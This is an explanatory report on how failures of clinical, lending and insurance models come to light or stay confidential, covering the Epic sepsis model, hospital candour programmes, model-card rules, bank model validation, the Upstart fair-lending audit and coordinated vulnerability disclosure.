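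The public sees mostly statistics and general warnings. Safety organisations can send anonymous data to a national network of databases, and some publish alerts. ECRI, a non-profit that runs one of the best-known safety organisations, ranked AI first on its list of health technology hazards for 2025 and the misuse of AI chatbots first for 2026. Such lists draw on expert judgement as well as reports. Hospitals can learn from them what sort of problem to look for, but usually not which product failed or how often.

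In October 2023 President Biden ordered the health department to work with patient safety organisations on a common way of recording clinical errors caused by AI, and on a central place to track them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Hospitals can still report AI failures voluntarily to independent bodies, as the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI recommend. There seems to be no public count of these reports, so outsiders can't tell whether legal protection has led to much reporting.

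### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure of a hospital AI model became public through a journal article. Epic, the largest US supplier of hospital record software, built a model that calculates a patient's risk of sepsis from vital signs, laboratory results and other data in the record. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it without FDA review. Epic's internal documents listed an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the model (random guessing scores 0.5), but the company had published little about how it reached those figures.

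Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan's health system tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. They reported an AUROC of 0.63 in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gave an alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Model gave no alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

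The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. It also added little to what doctors already knew, since they had promptly given antibiotics to all but 183 of the patients it caught.

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to catch as many possible cases as it can, and that doctors and nurses on a ward would want a higher one. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would then have missed even more patients with sepsis. The threshold also can't explain the gap between the AUROC of 0.63 and Epic's figures, because AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients and doesn't depend on where a hospital sets the alert. Epic made a stronger, related point that hospitals should adjust the model before using it, since a model retrained on local data might rank patients better.

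Timing probably explains much of the difference. In 2024 another Michigan team tested the model on about 77,000 hospital stays. When the team counted predictions from the whole stay, the model gave patients with sepsis a higher score than other patients 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when they counted only predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than a coin toss, when they counted only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have picked up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. A vendor can therefore truthfully report a high figure for a model that gives almost none of the early warning hospitals buy it for.

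The health news site STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. The changes addressed the main criticisms, though it is impossible to say how much Epic was responding to the paper and how much to private complaints.

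Publication took a long time to have any effect. The paper appeared 20 months after the last patient in the study left hospital, and news of the overhaul came 16 months after that. A confidential warning could have reached every hospital using the model much sooner, but only Epic had the full list of customers.

### Why university hospitals publish

Hundreds of hospitals had the data to repeat Michigan's test, but hardly any published results. University hospitals have researchers whose careers depend on papers, statisticians to help them, and an established procedure for ethical approval. Some universities also build their own models, so they may gain from showing that a vendor's model is weak. An analyst at a community hospital might get no credit for the same paper, and her employer would still risk annoying its main software supplier.

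Small numbers of patients are a less convincing explanation. A small hospital with 1,000 admissions a year and Michigan's 7% rate of sepsis would see 70 cases a year. If the model caught a third of them, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way, which is small enough to show that the model misses most cases. Checking for bias is much harder. If a tenth of those 70 patients were Black, the hospital would have only seven cases for judging how well the model worked for Black patients.

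Journals also want findings that matter to readers elsewhere. They are more likely to publish a large test of a model that hundreds of hospitals use than an account of one small hospital's false alarms, even if a neighbouring hospital would find the account more useful. The published evidence therefore comes mostly from teaching hospitals, which tend to have sicker patients and more specialists. A model could perform better or worse at other hospitals without anyone reporting it.

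University researchers also exposed the best-known case of bias in hospital software. The California Department of Justice (2026), in a letter to federal health officials, cites a 2019 study of an algorithm that chose patients for extra care. The algorithm used the cost of past care to estimate how ill people were. Black patients tend to have less access to care, so less is spent on them, and the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. Using one academic hospital's records, the researchers estimated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The developer confirmed the result on its own national data and worked with the researchers on a less biased version.

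Hospitals that rely on vendors to assess their software are unlikely to discover its failures themselves. When California's attorney general asked hospitals in 2022 how they checked their software for racial bias, many replied that they relied on the vendor's assessment, according to the California Department of Justice. Many also said vendors kept important information secret.

### Whether candour leads to more claims

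Hospitals have long feared that telling patients about mistakes will lead to lawsuits. The fear is reasonable because most injured patients never file a claim. In a study of New York hospitals in 1984, fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed one, and many presumably didn't know anyone had made a mistake.

Suppose a hospital negligently injures 1,000 patients over several years and 20 of them claim. If the hospital had told patients what happened, ten of those 20 would not have claimed, because some people sue mainly to get an explanation. But it would also have informed 400 patients who suspected nothing, and 5% of them, or 20 people, would have claimed. Total claims would have risen from 20 to 30, even though disclosure dissuaded half of the patients who would otherwise have sued.

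The University of Michigan's health system, where researchers later tested Epic's model, provides the most cited evidence that this need not happen. In 2001 it began to investigate injuries promptly, tell patients what it found, and offer compensation if its care had been unreasonable, while still defending care it considered reasonable. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that after the change, new claims fell 36%, from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient visits and stays, and lawsuits fell 65%, from 2.13 to 0.75. Spending on compensation and lawyers also fell by more than half.

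These are large effects, but the study covered one health system and had no comparison group. Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan during part of the period. The programme combined candour with early payment and efforts to make care safer, so the effect of candour alone is unknown.

Later, better-controlled studies in Massachusetts found smaller benefits. A 2017 study followed injuries at two academic hospitals and two community hospitals that had adopted similar programmes. Only 5% of the events led to claims or lawsuits, and the median payment when the hospital owed compensation was $75,000. A 2018 study compared such hospitals with others that had no programme. Trends in claims and defence costs improved at some of the hospitals with programmes and didn't change significantly at the rest. Candour with compensation did not worsen these trends at any of them, which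 may matter more to hospital lawyers than the size of the savings.

Laws that only protect apologies have a weaker record. Most US states prevent plaintiffs from using a doctor's expression of sympathy as evidence, though many of these laws don't protect an admission of fault. Ho and Liu (2011) found that the laws led to faster settlements and lower payments for serious injuries. But they used a national database that leaves out claims that ended without a payment.

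McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) had data on unpaid claims too, from an insurer that covered about 90% of US doctors in one specialty. They found that apology laws made lawsuits more likely and payments larger for doctors who didn't regularly operate, but had little effect on surgeons. One explanation is that a patient usually notices a surgical error anyway, while an apology for a missed diagnosis may be the first sign of an error. States that passed these laws may have differed in other ways from states that didn't, and the studies measured the effect of the laws rather than of actual apologies.

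A wrong prediction by an AI model is more like a missed diagnosis than a surgical slip, so a hospital that discloses the error without offering compensation could well face more claims. The Massachusetts results suggest that a hospital can limit this risk by offering to pay when it is at fault. No comparable study has covered AI errors.

Telling a patient about an error, unlike publishing it, does not inform other hospitals. A hospital can also tell a family that it treated sepsis too late without mentioning the software. Settlements often keep the matter private. Of 124 malpractice settlements by a large academic health system in Texas that researchers examined, 110 contained a non-disclosure clause.

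### The rule on model cards

The US government has tried requiring vendors to disclose more about their models before anything goes wrong. ONC finalised a rule called HTI-1 in December 2023. From January 2025, it required developers of federally certified health software to show users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supplied, such as who funded it, what data it was trained on, its known risks and how well it had performed in tests. People often call such a summary a **model card** and compare it to the nutrition label on food. The card was for users, not the public, but developers also had to disclose publicly how they managed risks, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024).

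In December 2025, less than a year after the requirement took effect, ONC proposed abolishing it in a rule called HTI-5. The final version, which came out in October 2026, cut 14 of ONC's 60 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34, but it still removed both the model cards and the duty to manage risks, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, the auditor of the US Congress.

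ONC mainly argued that hardly anyone used the cards. It wrote in its proposal that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to read them, and that no public evidence showed "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened one. It also had no evidence that the cards had improved care, for instance by getting hospitals to drop a deficient algorithm (Healthcare Dive, 2025). ONC added that other technology companies in healthcare had no such duty, and that removing it would encourage innovation. The estimated saving of $1.55 billion is for the whole rule, so it doesn't show what the cards alone cost.

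Critics reply that ONC considered the wrong readers. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, an essay by the head of the company Precoh, argues that the cards were meant for software buyers and auditors, who could use them to compare vendors. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and some made the same point. Much of this software also falls outside FDA review.

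The California Department of Justice cites a Coalition for Health AI survey in which about 90% of more than 150 responses rated transparency as important. But the respondents belonged to a group that promotes responsible AI, and people who value transparency don't necessarily read model cards. The coalition has also introduced its own model cards at 36 health systems. This shows demand for them, though opponents of the mandate could reply that hospitals can get the cards without it.

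Neither side has good evidence on whether the cards worked. ONC found no published results, but that means little because a year was too short to expect many. The cards' supporters can't name a hospital that rejected a bad model because of a card. ONC could have asked hospitals about this in the annual survey it already uses to measure local testing.

A card might have helped somewhat in the Epic case. A careful buyer who saw antibiotic orders on the list of inputs could have asked whether the model was predicting sepsis or picking up on doctors' existing suspicion of it. But the vendor writes the card, mostly from its own tests, and the card doesn't include what other hospitals have found since installing the model.

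Hospitals can still demand the same 31 facts in their purchasing contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital chain may well succeed, but a small independent hospital has much less power to insist, even though it needs the information more because it is less likely to test a model itself.

When a government body deploys AI, outsiders can also learn about failures by suing for its records. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, did this for a Medicare pilot that uses AI to help decide in advance whether to cover certain treatments. Nonalgorithmic summarises the records. In the first three months, Medicare's administrators sent compliance demands to four of the six AI vendors without announcing it. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review of the rest raised the total to 84%, so reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI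 had not. That share is a useful measure of how much the human check matters, but it is not an error rate, because the system was supposed to pass doubtful cases to a person. A private hospital that logs how often its staff override a model could publish the same measure.

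## Banks, lenders and insurers

Large banks probably document their models' failures more thoroughly than most other companies that deploy AI, but they publish almost none of this. A hospital may never test the sepsis model it bought, whereas a large US bank normally lists its models, has people who didn't build them look for faults, and records what they find. Managers and government examiners can read these records, but customers and other lenders almost never see them.

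### How a bank records a model's faults

Bankers call this work **model risk management**. In the United States it developed around SR 11-7, guidance issued in 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance covered all statistical models, under a definition broad enough to include AI that scores loan applicants.

A bank with a new model for personal loans first enters it in an inventory, which typically lists the model's purpose, owner and data, and any other models that rely on it. Before the bank uses the model, validators examine its design and test it on loans that the developers set aside. The guidance called for "effective challenge", meaning that validators need the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them and the standing to get them fixed.

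Validators also compare the model's predictions with what borrowers later did. Suppose the model predicted that 120 of 2,000 self-employed borrowers would default, and only 70 did. If the prediction were right, chance would rarely move the count by more than about 20. The model therefore overstates the risk of these borrowers, and the bank has probably rejected similar applicants who would have repaid.

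The validators write this up as a finding, usually with a severity rating, a likely cause and a deadline for the repair. Until the model is repaired, the bank may limit its use, for example by having a loan officer review every self-employed applicant the model rejects. Staff keep monitoring the model after the repair and rebuild it if its errors fall outside an agreed range.

The bank now has a document explaining whom the model misjudged, by how much and why, which would be useful to another lender with similar data. Such documents seldom become public unless something has gone badly wrong. In January 2013 JPMorgan Chase published an account of trading losses of about $6 billion. One cause was a spreadsheet in a new risk model that divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the trades look less risky. By then the losses were notorious and the US Senate was investigating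 them.

### The 2026 guidance and generative AI

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The steps are much the same, and banks should still validate models they buy, even if the vendor won't show them the code. But the regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and most US banks are far smaller. They state that they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

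The new guidance (SR 26-2) excludes generative AI, such as chatbots built on language models, and AI agents because the regulators consider both new and changing quickly. It covers other AI, such as a bank's machine-learning credit model. The regulators say only that a bank's ordinary risk management should determine how it controls the excluded tools.

In November 2026 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework, aimed mainly at generative AI and agents. It refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", a term from a recent executive order. Examiners can use it to ask what a system may do, who is accountable for it and how the bank would recover from a failure. But it creates no supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape,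 2026) reported that state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, had published their own list of questions and documents for examiners two months earlier.

Examiners are therefore asking more about AI while banks have fewer firm duties to document it. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has objected to another recent change, which makes it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism of a bank (Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). If banks respond by validating less, they will produce fewer findings that they could keep secret or that anyone could act on.

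### When silence is a legal duty

US banks can't publish what examiners conclude about them without the regulator's permission, even in a filing to investors. Examination reports, ratings and related correspondence are **confidential supervisory information**, which legally belongs to the regulator. A bank can share it with its own directors and staff and, under certain conditions, with outside lawyers and auditors. Anyone who leaks it risks prosecution.

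This duty explains why banks don't discuss their examinations, but not why they don't publish their own tests. Under the Federal Reserve's rules, a document that a bank writes for its own business purposes is not confidential supervisory information while the bank holds it, unless it repeats something the examiners said. If validators find in March that the model misjudges self-employed borrowers, and examiners complain in June that the bank is slow to fix it, the bank may publish the March finding but not the June complaint.

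Regulators publish formal enforcement orders, but most of their criticism doesn't lead to one. They also receive urgent reports in confidence. US banks must tell their regulator about a serious breach within 36 hours, according to *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026). The regulators have said they will tell banks within 72 hours if their own systems leak banks' data, though banks can't enforce this promise.

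The European Union has a more detailed system under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. A firm must notify its regulator of a major technology incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must then send an update and a final report on the cause. It must also tell its clients if the incident affects their financial interests. The European supervisory authorities publish a yearly summary that doesn't name the firms.

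These rules are designed for outages, lost data and attacks. A bank may have to report that its lending system stopped working for an afternoon, but probably not that the system ran smoothly for a year while rejecting good borrowers, because nothing has compromised the security of the bank's systems. Unlawful discrimination by a credit model could instead fall under the AI Act's reporting duties once they apply.

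### How banks pool their losses

Banks share information about some of their failures with one another. ORX, a non-profit association that banks founded in 2002, collects data on its members' operational losses, which come from faulty processes, human error, broken systems or outside events such as fraud. Members report each loss of €20,000 or more, with its amount, dates, type, line of business and region. ORX removes the banks' identities and gives members the pooled data, so a bank can see whether its losses from payment errors, for example, are unusually high. Outsiders get summary reports with totals and trends. ORX also runs a news service on losses that are already public.

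Banks have a reason to report their losses, because only those that do get the shared data. Regulators gave them another reason through international rules agreed in 2004, under which banks that wanted to use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against operational losses had to use data on other banks' losses as well as their own.

ORX's method would need several changes to work for AI failures. It counts money that the bank lost, but a bank that wrongly rejects borrowers mostly forgoes income, which loss databases generally leave out. The harm to the borrowers isn't recorded either. If a chatbot misquotes a fee to 5,000 customers and the bank refunds each of them €3, the total of €15,000 is below the threshold. An AI database would need a second threshold based on how many people a failure affected. It would also need to record near misses and the number of decisions each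 system made, so that members could calculate failure rates.

AI failures are also hard to classify. The standard categories for bank losses put a model error in the same broad group as a clerk's typing mistake. ORX's newer list has a separate category for models, but members would also have to record whether the model was AI, who supplied it and which version they used. Those details are the most useful to other banks and the hardest to anonymise, since naming a product that only one member uses identifies that member. ORX could withhold a product's name until, for example, five members had reported it.

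### Why Upstart let outsiders test its model

The fullest public account of a lender's AI model came from a dispute. Upstart supplies banks with an AI model that uses unusual data, including applicants' education, to decide who gets a loan and at what interest rate. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that otherwise similar applicants paid more for loans if they had attended colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed the findings. Five senators wrote to the company, and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, joined the advocacy group in demanding information.

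That December the three parties signed the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020). Upstart would pay up to $1.75 million for the law firm Relman Colfax to test the model with help from statisticians. In return, the two groups withdrew their request for information and promised not to sue Upstart under the fair-lending laws while the agreement lasted. Upstart went public later that month, which may have given it another reason to calm the dispute.

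The contract partly protected the monitor's independence. The monitor's fee couldn't depend on its conclusions, and it had the final say on the wording of its reports after hearing objections. But the monitor couldn't publish the specific results of any test or Upstart's commercial secrets. All sides also agreed to try to keep the public reports from implying that Upstart had broken the law. Upstart promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations, but if it refused, the groups' main remedy was to end the agreement and sue.

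### How the monitor measured disparities

Lenders outside the mortgage market usually don't know applicants' race, so the monitor had to estimate it. As Relman Colfax explained in the second of four reports, the method combines surnames with addresses. Someone with an estimated 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being white counts half toward each group.

The monitor then divided each group's approval rate by that of a comparison group, as the researchers who studied pymetrics did, but with a stricter cutoff of 0.90 instead of 0.80. Only the ratio for Black applicants fell below the cutoff. Women had a lower approval rate than men, but their ratio was above 0.90, and no group's interest rates differed enough to exceed a separate threshold. The monitor found no evidence that any single input was a proxy for race, but its method couldn't rule out that a combination of inputs was.

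A low ratio doesn't prove that a model is unlawful. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, as the monitor applied it, a lender may use a model that disadvantages a group if the model serves a legitimate business need and no **less discriminatory alternative** would serve that need equally well. The monitor searched for alternatives by dropping different combinations of inputs and changing the model's settings, then measured how accurately each version predicted borrowers' payments.

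The third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), compares two of these alternatives with Upstart's model:

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Change in loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both alternatives raised the approval ratio for Black applicants, and Model 4 brought every group's ratio to at least 0.90. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2 and rejected Model 4 as too inaccurate. But Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor recommended that the company run the same search on future versions.

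### The disagreement over accuracy

Upstart and the monitor could not agree on how much accuracy an alternative model may lose. A simplified example shows why. Suppose Upstart's model scores errors of 500, 520, 480, 510 and 490 on five samples of loans, and an alternative is five points worse on every sample. The monitor would consider the alternative good enough because its average error of 505 is within the uncertainty of Upstart's average, which is 500 plus or minus about seven points. Upstart would compare the two models sample by sample, see a gap of five points every time and conclude that the alternative is worse.

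Upstart's method is better at detecting which model is more accurate, because both models are tested on the same easy and hard samples. But it can detect differences too small to matter. When the monitor tested a simplified version of the model on loans from a later period, an alternative went from 8.9 points worse to 0.4 points worse. The monitor was cautious about this result, partly because it had used some of the later data to choose the alternative's inputs. Model 2 was also practically identical to Upstart's model at predicting default alone.

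The margin in the monitor's rule depends on the number of samples. It was 10 points with five samples, but would have been about five points with the 15 that Upstart uses. The amount of accuracy a business can acceptably lose shouldn't depend on that number. A limit on lost profit would be more direct, but the estimates in the table aren't precise enough to support one. They assume that Upstart's model is exactly right, although the monitor had found that it overestimated defaults.

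Financial incentives also explain Upstart's position. Upstart would have earned more fees from more accepted loans, but the banks and investors who fund the loans would have borne the expected loss and could have taken their money elsewhere.

Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), records that Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including a test before every update. But the monitor warned that if an alternative model must be exactly as accurate as the original, lenders will rarely adopt one, and even elaborate testing could become "window-dressing". In a joint release, Upstart said its own approach could substantially reduce the disparities, but the monitor did not check this claim.

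### What the Upstart reports left out

Because of the contract, readers know only that the approval ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, not whether it was 0.89 or 0.60. The monitor also withheld the definition of its main measure of error. Meanwhile, Upstart publishes figures that favour it. In a submission to the FDIC, Hoopes reported for the company that in 2023 its model approved 116% more Black applicants than a traditional model would have, at interest rates 34% lower. Both findings can be true, because a model can approve twice as many Black applicants as an older one and still approve them less often than white applicants.

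According to Relman Colfax, the reports described common testing methods in unusual detail, and some private companies used them to improve their own checks. Upstart seems to have survived the embarrassment. It told reporters that such disparities were "an industry-wide challenge" (National Mortgage News, *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*). But few lenders have followed its example, and the pressure to do so has weakened because the OCC stopped examining banks for disparate impact in July 2025.

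### Failures that regulators and courts bring out

Most lenders' failures become public without their consent. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general. According to the National Law Review, the allegations were that the company had not tested its AI models for unfair effects, had used default rates at applicants' colleges in a way that hurt some racial groups, and had given rejected applicants inaccurate reasons. Other lenders can learn from this which inputs and practices to check, but not how large the effect was. A company that never ran the test may not have known that either.

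Insurers have similar reasons to keep quiet. Many US states now expect insurers to document how they use AI and to show examiners the records on request, but not to publish them. The best-known dispute concerns UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary naviHealth used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need care after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued in Minnesota, alleging that the company used these estimates to cut off care that doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth replied that the tool helps to plan care and isn't used to decide coverage. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and bad faith proceed.

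The lawsuit attracted attention for its claim that the algorithm had a 90% error rate. That figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the complaint says only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about whether the other 9,980 denials were correct. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90%. But if most patients are too ill or tired to appeal, thousands of wrong denials could go unnoticed. UnitedHealth could give the public a better estimate by having independent doctors review a random sample of denials and publishing the results.

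A Senate subcommittee obtained better figures by demanding internal records. It reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's insurance arm had refused 10.9% of requests for this kind of care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The insurer was automating more of its reviews during that period, but the figures don't show that an algorithm caused the increase or that the extra refusals were wrong. The public would not have known about the increase without the subcommittee's powers.

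### Whether the secrecy is worth its cost

Banks and their regulators defend confidentiality partly because it encourages frankness. A validator who expects journalists to read her report may soften it, as lawyers did with reports on cyberattacks. This is a good argument against publishing every finding as soon as someone writes it. It is a weaker argument against publishing summary results, such as approval ratios, which leave less room for softening.

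Regulators also fear that bad news could start a run, in which depositors all try to withdraw their money at once. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve released its confidential files, which showed that the bank had 31 unresolved findings from examiners and had changed the assumptions in an interest-rate model in a way that made its risks look smaller. Publishing this earlier might have caused the run sooner. But secrecy could protect the bank only if examiners made it fix its problems, and they did not do so in time. The argument for secrecy also applies only to models that measure whether a bank is solvent, since depositors are unlikely to withdraw their money because a chatbot misquotes fees.

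Secrecy also prevents some gaming. A criminal who knows which payments a fraud model misses can make similar ones, so a bank has good reason to keep that finding secret even after partly fixing the model. Most errors in credit models don't carry this risk.

Secrecy harms customers more than it harms banks. Rejected applicants can't challenge an error they don't know about, and lenders that buy the same model or use the same data may repeat it. Regulators see many banks' findings, so they could reduce this harm without exposing any one bank. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, described problems in several credit card lenders' scoring models without naming the lenders. Some of the models used more than 1,000 inputs, and the bureau's staff had found alternatives that seemed to predict about as well with smaller racial disparities. Other lenders could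 use this to improve their own search for alternatives, but applicants whom the unnamed lenders had rejected still couldn't tell that the findings were about them.

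## Security researchers and the disclosure of flaws

Software companies publish security flaws in their own products every day, often with a severity score and the name of the outsider who found the flaw. They do this because researchers can often find and announce a flaw without the company's help or permission.

In 1988, after a worm spread across the internet, the US government funded CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports of flaws to vendors. Many vendors took months to act on a report or ignored it. In 1993 researchers began publishing full details of flaws on a mailing list called Bugtraq, whether or not a fix existed. Vendors found this hard to ignore, but criminals could read the list too.

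Most of the industry settled on a compromise called **coordinated vulnerability disclosure**, in which the finder tells the vendor about a flaw first and publishes it after the vendor fixes it or a deadline passes. CERT adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in many companies' software, made 90 days a common standard after 2014.

### From private report to public notice

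Suppose a researcher finds that the software behind a retailer's help page lets her see other customers' orders. She sends the vendor a private report with steps to reproduce the problem. The vendor should acknowledge the report within a few days, confirm that the flaw is real and judge how serious it is. The disclosure deadline usually runs from the day of the report, and both sides keep the flaw secret while the vendor writes and tests a fix. If other vendors' products share the flaw, CERT can coordinate the vendors so that one company's announcement doesn't expose another's customers.

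After releasing a fix, the vendor publishes a notice listing the affected versions. The flaw gets a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that the non-profit MITRE has run since 1999 with US government funding. The number gives customers, vendors and scanning tools a shared way to identify the flaw. The notice normally credits the researcher, which costs the vendor nothing and can help her find work.

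According to the security company VulnCheck, the frontier lab Anthropic gives maintainers 90 days to fix flaws that its AI finds in their software, with possible extensions of 14 days. After a fix is released, Anthropic waits 45 days before publishing details so that users have time to install it.

Before releasing the details of each report, Anthropic also publishes a fingerprint, a short code computed from the report's contents. When the details come out, anyone can recompute the code to check that nobody has altered them. A hospital could use the same method to commit to a finding about a sepsis model while the vendor works on a fix.

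### Why vendors cooperate

A vendor can't keep a flaw secret by ignoring the researcher who found it, because she can publish it once her 90-day deadline passes. The vendor can decide only whether a fix will be ready by then. Managers who hid cyberattacks from investors, by contrast, could hope that nobody would find out.

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models disclosure as a game between a software vendor and a public body that sets the deadline for making a flaw public. The vendor bears only part of the harm to its customers, so without pressure it patches later than is best for society. A shorter deadline makes the vendor patch sooner, but one that is too short exposes customers before a fix exists.

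This pressure works only if an outsider can get access to the product, test it without serious legal risk and prove what went wrong. A researcher can usually do all three when the product is a web browser, but can rarely do any of them when it is a bank's credit model.

### Whether disclosure speeds up repairs

The standard evidence is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), which found that disclosure made vendors nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. A vendor with a 1% chance of patching each flaw on a given day would take about 69 days to fix half of its flaws. At 2.5%, it would take about 28. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws and more slowly to flaws that CERT had not disclosed, which suggests that their response depends partly on who publishes the flaw.

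Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) plotted the team's raw data, from 2001 to 2003, and found the opposite pattern, with publicly disclosed flaws staying open longer than those only the vendor knew about. This is possibly because researchers reported the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fixed those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, the post concluded that private reports led to waits about 35% longer, but that seems to be a misreading of the model. The model estimates how fast patches arrive, so a positive figure for private reports should mean shorter waits, unless the labels in the data are reversed. The re-analysis therefore doesn't confirm the original result, and both rely on data about software from more than 20 years ago.

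Disclosure also cost vendors money. In *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, Telang and Wattal (2007) found that a vendor's share price fell by about 0.6% when someone announced a flaw, an average loss of $0.86 billion. These figures imply a typical market value of around $140 billion, so the result mostly describes very large companies. The loss was larger for severe flaws. It was also larger when no patch was ready, which gave vendors a reason to meet the deadline.

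Investors did not punish a vendor more when an outsider found a flaw than when the vendor found it. Telang concluded from this that a company that discovers its own flaw does better to fix it quietly in the next version. Companies that hid cyberattacks seem to have fared worse when outsiders exposed the attacks, but investors have less reason to be angry about a flaw that nobody has exploited.

AI has since made it riskier both to publish flaws and to keep quiet about them. According to Greig (2026), in *Google*, the company's security researchers found that hackers are getting better at using AI to study patches and attack customers who haven't installed them. Attackers had exploited 141 of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. But attackers can also study a patch released without an announcement, so they may learn of the flaw while customers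 don't know they need to install the fix quickly.

### Bounties and safe harbours

Many companies run a **bug bounty**, which pays outsiders who report flaws. Rewards range from less than a hundred dollars to more than a million. Bounties attract people who might otherwise sell a flaw to criminals. They also give the company some control over disclosure, because many programmes pay only if the researcher stays silent until the company agrees to publication, and it may never agree.

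Bounties can also cover bias. In a 2021 contest, Twitter paid outsiders to look for bias in its cropping algorithm, and they found that it overlooked people with white hair or headscarves. Most AI bounties are narrower. Google's programme defines four kinds of attack on an AI's instructions and accepts reports on three, according to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The programme sends complaints about harmful content to a separate channel.

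Testing someone else's system can break hacking laws, copyright law or a website's terms of use. Companies can offer a **safe harbour**, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow stated rules. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith *security* research under the main federal hacking law.

People who test AI for unfairness have less protection than people who test it for security flaws. A researcher might, for example, open 500 accounts under different names to see whether a lender's chatbot treats some groups worse. In 2020 a federal judge held that testing job sites for discrimination with fake accounts didn't violate the hacking law, but a company could still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a copyright exemption for research into bias and other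 harmful output from generative AI.

### Sharing in confidence

Companies also warn each other about attacks without telling the public. US banks set up an information-sharing centre in 1999, and hospitals and other industries have their own. Members typically label each warning to show how far others may pass it on.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 supports this exchange. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* lists the law's main protections: companies face less liability for sharing information, agencies can withhold it from public-records releases, and sharing it doesn't waive legal privilege.

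The cyber threat-sharing act expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since extended it for short periods. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the current extension ends on 11 December 2026 and that banks and utilities want the protections to last through 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has insisted that any long renewal include a provision on speech. A stopgap spending bill in the House would briefly extend the act again (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

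The 2025 lapse lasted about six weeks and offers a rough test of how much fear of liability matters. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that sharing slowed but didn't collapse. The health industry's sharing centre found companies less willing to give the government important information, and a software trade group said more lawyers were joining the discussions. Both groups represent industries that want the law renewed, and companies may have expected Congress to restore the protection retroactively, as it later did. Even so, their accounts suggest that liability discourages sharing but isn't the only thing that does.

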